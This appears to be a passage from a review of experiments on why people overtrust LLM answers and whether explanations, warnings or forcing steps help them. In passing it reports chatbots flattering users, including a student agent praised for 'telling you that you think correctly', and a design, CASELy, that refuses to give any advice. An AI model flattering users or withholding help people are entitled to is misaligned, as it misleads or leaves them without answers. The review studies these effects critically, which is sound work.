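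An explanation can sometimes reveal an error by contradicting itself. One of the wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment was that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this, and none of the 12 for right answers did.

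People agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, so the difference may partly reflect the three questions in which they occurred. Either way, most people missed or ignored the contradictions.

Contradictions can also appear between answers. In an earlier study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people ask ChatGPT questions. One participant noticed that it gave 2008 and then 2006 as the year of Tesla's first car, and reached the right answer after three more rounds of questions. But asking again was not generally a good test. When participants repeated their tasks with follow-up prompts, they gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases, while their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. Some said they felt surer because ChatGPT had kept giving the same answer, but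 it could also repeat the same mistake.

Missing information is harder to notice than a contradiction. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in step-by-step reasoning that GPT-4V had generated about moral scenarios, each consisting of a picture and a short text. They asked 800 people to read one example each and say whether the reasoning contained an error. People reported an error in 69% of cases with a contradiction and 66% of cases with an invented detail, but only 39% of cases with a missing step. They also reported an error in 16% of cases where none had been planted. Missing steps barely reduced agreement with the model's verdict, and they were the most common flaw the researchers found in the unaltered reasoning of six models.

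Park and colleagues found that confident wording, such as "it is evident that", made people less likely to notice errors. The estimated effect would lower a detection rate of 66% to about 54%. The researchers asked participants directly whether there was an error, so people reading for their own purposes would probably catch fewer.

### Watching the model reason

Many current models generate a long stretch of working before they answer, and some interfaces show it, or a summary of it, as the model's "thinking". The working often makes the answer more accurate, but it doesn't necessarily show how the model reached that answer. Something in the prompt can push the model towards an answer without appearing in any of the steps. LLMs can also produce reasons for wrong answers as well as right ones. To get their explanations, Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT why the right answer was correct and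 then why the wrong one was, and it wrote a paragraph for each.

In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) varied how they showed an LLM's reasoning to 68 people who were checking simple facts. The reasoning appeared with the answer, after a short delay, or when the participant pressed a button. It was either correct or flawed, and it ended with a sentence expressing confidence, a sentence expressing doubt, or neither.

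| | Accepted the answer |
|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 94% |
| Flawed reasoning | 86% |
| Sentence expressing confidence | 96% |
| No such sentence | 91% |
| Sentence expressing doubt | 84% |

Timing made no reliable difference, though with 22 or 23 people in each group, the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest one. One sentence expressing confidence or doubt changed acceptance by 12 points, more than a flaw in the reasoning did.

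"Correct" here describes the reasoning, not the answer. In the example that Sun and colleagues give, the LLM answers that Miami is not on the West Coast. The flawed reasoning places Miami in California but still reaches that true conclusion. Anyone who rejected the answer because of that error rejected a right answer. The experiment therefore shows that people respond to flaws in reasoning, but it does not show that reading the reasoning helps them catch wrong answers. It also had no group that saw answers without any reasoning available.

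Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, did include such a group. They gave high-school graduates eight science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which were too hard for most of them to solve. The answers came from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, and half were wrong. Each group had 25 people. The last column of the table, calculated from the two before it, measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones:

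| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Summary of R1's working | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| R1's full working | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

In Palod and colleagues' figures, R1's full working helped people tell right answers from wrong ones as well as the two-sided arguments did. It raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. Palod and colleagues nevertheless conclude that only the two-sided arguments helped. Those arguments mainly differed by making people more cautious, which is useful when half the answers are wrong. Even this advantage is uncertain. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a drop in acceptance from 54% to 47% could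 easily be chance. Bansal and colleagues had tested a similar approach, adding an argument for a second answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI's low-confidence answers less often but did not become more accurate overall.

Participants could tell little about where an explanation came from. The argument for R1's answer came from DeepSeek V3, which had no part in producing that answer. But participants found the argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83% of the time, compared with 57% for R1's own working. When they found R1's working helpful, they accepted 87% of its answers, but only 56% of their judgments were right, compared with 67% when they didn't find it helpful.

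### Clues the user can check

An explanation may help more when it points to something the user can already see. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams alongside 16 AI systems, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On some questions, a team first agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two of the systems, with confidence scores and explanations, and could change its own answer.

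One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The team said nitrogen. One system reasoned correctly but got the arithmetic wrong and answered carbon with 93% confidence. The other answered nitrogen with 87% confidence. The players could check the arithmetic themselves (boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9, so the midpoint is element 7, nitrogen), and they kept their answer.

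Teams with a wrong first answer abandoned it 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. This is a correlation, and systems that cited clues may also have been better in other ways. Gor and colleagues compared 57 features of the explanations and found that coherent reasoning was among the best predictors of a right answer. Players' choices were more closely associated with surface features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations. Only grounding in evidence was among the top six predictors of both right answers and players' choices.

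Explanations also played a small part in what players said. Agreement between AI systems accounted for 55% of the decisions in which teams revised their answers with AI help, and explanations for 4%. Relying on agreement can mislead teams. When one system repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the right answer from the other system 64.5% of the time. Agreement is good evidence if two systems tend to make different mistakes, but systems built on the same model may well make the same ones.

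### When is a cue evidence?

A link, an explanation or a second opinion is evidence for an answer only if it is more likely to appear, or to pass a check, when the answer is right than when it is wrong. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds after the cue = odds before × (chance of the cue if the answer is right ÷ chance of the cue if it is wrong)

Suppose a chatbot answers 80% of questions about leases correctly, so the odds that a given answer is right are 4 to 1. If it puts a link under every answer, the link may look reassuring, but its presence doesn't change the odds because right and wrong answers both have one. Now suppose a tenant opens the lease at the clause the chatbot cites, and that such clauses support 90% of its right answers and 15% of its wrong ones. If the clause supports the answer, the odds are multiplied by 6 (0.90 ÷ 0.15) and rise to 24 to 1, a 96% chance that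 the answer is right. If it doesn't, the odds are multiplied by 0.10 ÷ 0.85, and the chance falls to about 32%.

The same arithmetic explains why contradictions are worth looking for, even though finding none is only weak evidence that an answer is right. In Kim and colleagues' materials, all 12 explanations for right answers were consistent, but so were 9 of the 12 for wrong answers. The ratio for a consistent explanation is therefore 1.33, which would raise the tenant's 80% to only about 84%.

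The ratio also depends on who does the checking. A patient who can't follow a journal article on a drug interaction may think it supports the answer about as often when the answer is wrong as when it is right, so her ratio stays close to 1 even after reading it.

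## Do warnings and forced reflection work?

Confidence scores, hedges and sources give users information about an answer. Designers can also try to make users more careful without changing the answer, by warning them or by adding a step that makes them think before they accept it. Such a step is called a cognitive forcing function. Doctors used these before AI designers did, including checklists, pauses before settling on a diagnosis, and rules requiring them to exclude an alternative first.

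### Answer first, wait or ask

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that had a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested swaps and gave reasons. It picked the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it failed to recognise that ingredient and suggested removing one already low in carbohydrates.

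Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs. They chose their own swap before seeing the AI's and could then change it, or waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
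| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 points, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Forcing also did not reliably improve accuracy across all the meals. The AI was wrong on a quarter of them, so the 19-point accuracy gain on those meals alone would have raised overall accuracy by nearly 5 points. Overall accuracy rose by only 1 point, which implies that people did about 5 points worse when the AI was right (roughly 67% instead of 72%). If these effects stayed the same with a better or worse AI, forcing would improve overall accuracy only when the AI was right less than about 79% of the time.

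The extra caution was at least selective, since people rejected more of the wrong suggestions than of the right ones. In the earlier example of three users, the one who had read a warning rejected right and wrong suggestions equally often.

#### More thought or less convenience?

Buçinca and colleagues based their designs on dual-process theory, and their result fits its prediction that people catch more errors when prompted to deliberate. But the added effort and delay could also explain the result. People accept an AI's answer partly to save time, and someone who has to wait 30 seconds anyway can work on the problem without losing any more time. In the design where people click a button to see the AI's suggestion, a person who never clicks can't follow a wrong one, however little she thinks. The three designs did not differ reliably, so comparing them doesn't show which explanation is right.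 Participants also found the task no harder with forcing (2.84 out of 5) than without it (2.86), which is some evidence against the idea that forcing made them think much harder. Researchers could test this by filling the 30 seconds with an unrelated memory task. If people still followed fewer wrong suggestions, extra deliberation during the wait would probably not be the reason.

#### Who benefits, and who minds?

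Buçinca and colleagues worried that forcing might mainly help people who already enjoy thinking hard, so they split participants by need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct swaps from 2% to 11% among high scorers and from 3% to 6% among low scorers, but the change among low scorers was not reliable. The gains were similar for the simpler choice of which ingredient to remove (21 points for high scorers and 17 for low scorers). The researchers tested each group separately, and a reliable gain in only one group does not prove that the groups differ.

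High scorers also trusted the AI less with forcing, with ratings falling from 3.89 to 3.56 out of 5, and their wish to use the system often fell from 3.75 to 3.44. Low scorers' ratings did not change reliably. Across all participants, the only reliably worse rating was for complexity, with the system rated as more complex (2.95, up from 2.64).

The paper's abstract describes a stronger trade-off, in which people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The main evidence is that people who trusted and liked the system more did worse when it was wrong. This correlation could mean that people who trust an AI follow it.

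### Three ways to slow down a chatbot's user

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested whether reducing overreliance increases underreliance. The 400 participants answered two hard logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. They answered alone, saw advice written by GPT-4o, and answered again. Half the advice on the logic questions was wrong.

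One group saw plain advice. Another saw the same advice with a disclaimer that reminded them to verify it. A third saw uncertain words highlighted in red or pink. The last group got an "implicit answer", an argument for one option that never named it, so they had to work out which option it supported. For the logic questions, the table covers cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer. The last row, calculated from the other two, measures how well people told right advice from wrong:

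| | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Implicit answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Followed wrong advice | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| d′ | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.53 |

Highlighting and the implicit answer reliably reduced overreliance. People also seemed to follow less of the right advice, though these drops could be due to chance. If the measured effects are accurate and both kinds of mistake count equally, highlighting would cause more mistakes than it prevented when the AI was right in more than 56% of disagreements. For the implicit answer, the threshold is 70%.

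The trade-off was clearer with the jars, where the implicit answer left out the last step of the calculation. People moved their estimates towards bad advice 57% of the time, down from 85% with plain advice, and towards good advice 67% of the time, down from 91%. Their use of good advice fell almost as much as their use of bad advice, probably because some of them didn't bother to finish the calculation.

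Only the disclaimer seemed to make people follow wrong advice less often without also making them follow right advice less often. It was the only design that significantly improved the ratio between the two (p = .04), but that result could easily be luck, because Bo and colleagues compared this ratio with the control group's 12 times, across three designs and several definitions of reliance. The disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio for the jars, and no design significantly changed people's final accuracy on either task.

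All four groups answered first, so the experiment measures what these designs add for someone who has already tried the problem. A person who goes straight to a chatbot might react more strongly to the designs or not notice them.

### Questioning an AI's plan

Many AI tools now show a plan before or while they carry out a longer task. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing questions about such plans. Of the experiments covered here, theirs is the closest to supervising an AI agent that plans and acts. They asked 214 people to review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. They planted a flaw in three of the plans (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), which carried over into the draft.

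Before giving final feedback, one group had to choose a step in the plan and identify an assumption behind it. Another chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". The researchers defined overreliance as giving written feedback that accepted a flawed plan or draft.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most. But after they corrected for multiple comparisons, none of the forcing groups differed reliably from the control group in either overreliance or underreliance. The only reliable difference in overreliance was that people who looked for assumptions accepted fewer flawed plans than people who imagined a step failing. Looking for assumptions may have helped, or imagining a failure may have distracted people from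 the flaw.

People who looked for assumptions also changed their minds more often than the control group about whether the work was ready. This difference remained after the correction, but it disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks.

An appendix makes the results harder to interpret. In a model with similar adjustments, the group that looked for assumptions was the least accurate at judging whether the work had a flaw (33%, compared with 52% for the control group), and people also did better on flawed plans than on sound ones. Both findings reverse the unadjusted results, in which that group was the most accurate and people did better on sound plans. The reversals would make sense if the model had accidentally predicted wrong judgments instead of right ones. The paper doesn't explain the reversals and describes the two sets of results as consistent.

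Interviews with 12 other people suggest how a question about assumptions might help. One participant had skimmed a draft plan and didn't know where to start checking it. When asked to name an assumption, they went back to the plan and noticed that it seemed to depend on information the AI had not been given. Another participant preferred no questions because they got in the way.

Supervising an agent differs from this experiment in at least two ways. Participants could inspect the finished draft alongside the plan, while someone supervising an agent may have to approve a plan before seeing any result. Participants also faced no consequences for approving a bad plan, whereas an agent following one might delete the wrong files.

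### "Can make mistakes"

The simplest warning is a permanent line near the chat box, such as ChatGPT's notice that it "can make mistakes". It can only make users more cautious in general, because, like a link under every answer, it doesn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Most people already seem to know that chatbots make mistakes. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), from Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, surveyed 1,503 people in the US in May 2025. Of these, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. About three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they checked its output at least some of the time. The researchers also asked people to mark words they liked or disliked in sample messages. People disliked general warnings about mistakes and responded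 better to guidance on checking results and giving feedback, though these findings, like the survey figures, are self-reported.

There is less evidence about whether notices change behaviour. Bo and colleagues cite a classroom study in which a disclaimer reduced students' reliance on incorrect guidance from an LLM, but the disclaimer they tested themselves had mixed results. Blanchard and colleagues list a trial that compared ChatGPT's standard warning with no warning among medical students. The trial measured whether the students took diagnostic advice, not whether they verified it. Zhou and colleagues and Ventura and colleagues tested more detailed disclosures, which changed people's trust but did not clearly show them when trust was deserved.

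Experience may prompt more checking than notices do. The triggers Pyae's participants mentioned most were mathematical errors and made-up references, often ones they had encountered themselves. One participant became suspicious when a chatbot apologised and gave in without proper reasoning. A notice beside a list of references, asking users to confirm that each one exists, would at least tell them what to check and how.

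#### Habituation

Even a notice that works at first may lose its effect over time. Bo and colleagues raise the problem of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that repeatedly prove unfounded. They did not test it, and their participants saw the disclaimer only four times in about ten minutes. Most of the evidence comes from other fields. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people paid less attention to privacy and security warnings that were repeated or poorly matched to the situation.

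Better models could make users more likely to ignore warnings. If a chatbot is right 98% of the time, 49 out of 50 checks will find nothing wrong, and users may stop reading the warning, just as a boiler operator learns to ignore false alarms.

#### What friction costs a company

Forcing steps are harder to ignore than notices, but they take time and can annoy people. Buçinca and colleagues expect that systems with forcing functions may attract fewer users. Their participants did not reliably prefer the simpler designs overall, but Bo and colleagues report that all three of their designs made the advice seem less helpful. Participants in these experiments couldn't switch to another chatbot, so their ratings are only indirect evidence of how many users a system would lose.

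A company might also gain from friction if it prevented an expensive mistake, but users would notice every delay and rarely notice that a mistake had been prevented. Elangovan and colleagues argue that developers' interest in keeping people engaged is a reason for outsiders to build such tools.

### Interrupting only when it matters

One way to reduce the annoyance is to interrupt people only at certain moments. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest adding an extra click or a disclaimer at critical decision points, and Buçinca and colleagues propose forcing people to reflect only when software predicts that this would substantially improve the decision.

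If an AI is right on 95 of 100 questions and forcing has the same effects as in the experiment with meals, making people wait 30 seconds on every question would take 50 minutes. They would get about one more answer right where the AI was wrong, and about five fewer where it was right. If software instead flagged 4 of the 5 wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, and people waited only on those, they would wait about 14 times, or 7 minutes in total. They would gain about 0.8 right answers and lose about 0.5, so forcing would do slightly more good than harm.

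This depends on the software predicting errors well and on people staying careful when nothing interrupts them. Readers of highlighted text may have been careless with unmarked words.

Detecting a doubtful answer is also easier than detecting misplaced trust. In 2020, Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada proposed a method for detecting misplaced trust, in which software monitors when a person relies on automation and shows a cue when the reliance seems inappropriate. The software has to compare how well the machine and the person would each do the task, which may be feasible when the task is single and well defined. A chatbot asked about a drug dose would have to estimate its own accuracy and also work out whether the user is a pharmacist, a worried parent or someone with the leaflet open.

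*Safety Nudges*, a browser extension, takes the simpler approach of warning users. A second LLM, by default from a different developer, reviews each exchange with a chatbot for 14 kinds of problem, including overconfidence, possible hallucination and flattery. A small label under the reply shows whether it found any. Users can click the label for an explanation, and the extension highlights the relevant text where it can.

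Elangovan and colleagues tested the extension with 45 frequent chatbot users for two weeks. Nearly all said they became more aware of AI's potential harms, but their behaviour did not necessarily change noticeably. One participant reported putting less emotion into prompts after noticing how often the chatbot flattered them. The extension reacts only to what the chatbot writes, so it would flag a reply whether or not the user believed it. A label reporting no problems could also reassure people about errors that the second model had missed.

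Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, present a writing interface that shows people, as they write, how closely their text resembles the AI's suggestions. In a test with four people, it seemed to make them more aware of what they had reused. But a high similarity score doesn't mean that someone has relied on the AI too much, because the suggestion may have been good.

### A chatbot that gives no advice

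In *Trust by Design*, Hassan, Aboromi and Unkelos-Shpigel (2026) try to prevent overreliance by withholding advice. Their agent, CASELy, helps students reflect on difficult situations at university. After a student describes how they would respond to a scenario, it asks one open question at a time, based only on what the student wrote, and refuses to recommend anything. Hassan and colleagues argue that this calibrates trust because the agent never presents itself as an authority.

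Their pilot had four students, three of whom used the dialogue. Those three rated their experience 1.50 on average, while the fourth rated it 0. In interviews, one student appreciated being told that the decision was theirs. These are useful first impressions, but the researchers did not measure reliance or compare the students' trust with what the agent could do.

Some of the quotations also suggest the opposite. One student said that "he tells you that you think correctly", whether or not you do. Hassan and colleagues list this as evidence that the agent avoids flattery, but it sounds more like flattery. Before the dialogue begins, the system also scores students' answers on five social and emotional skills and suggests exercises, so students still receive judgments they might trust too much.

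An agent that only asks questions can't give a wrong dose or misread a lease. It may suit a student deciding how to handle a quarrel with a classmate, where the student knows more about the situation than any chatbot. But a tenant who wants to know whether her landlord may keep the deposit would still have to find the answer elsewhere.
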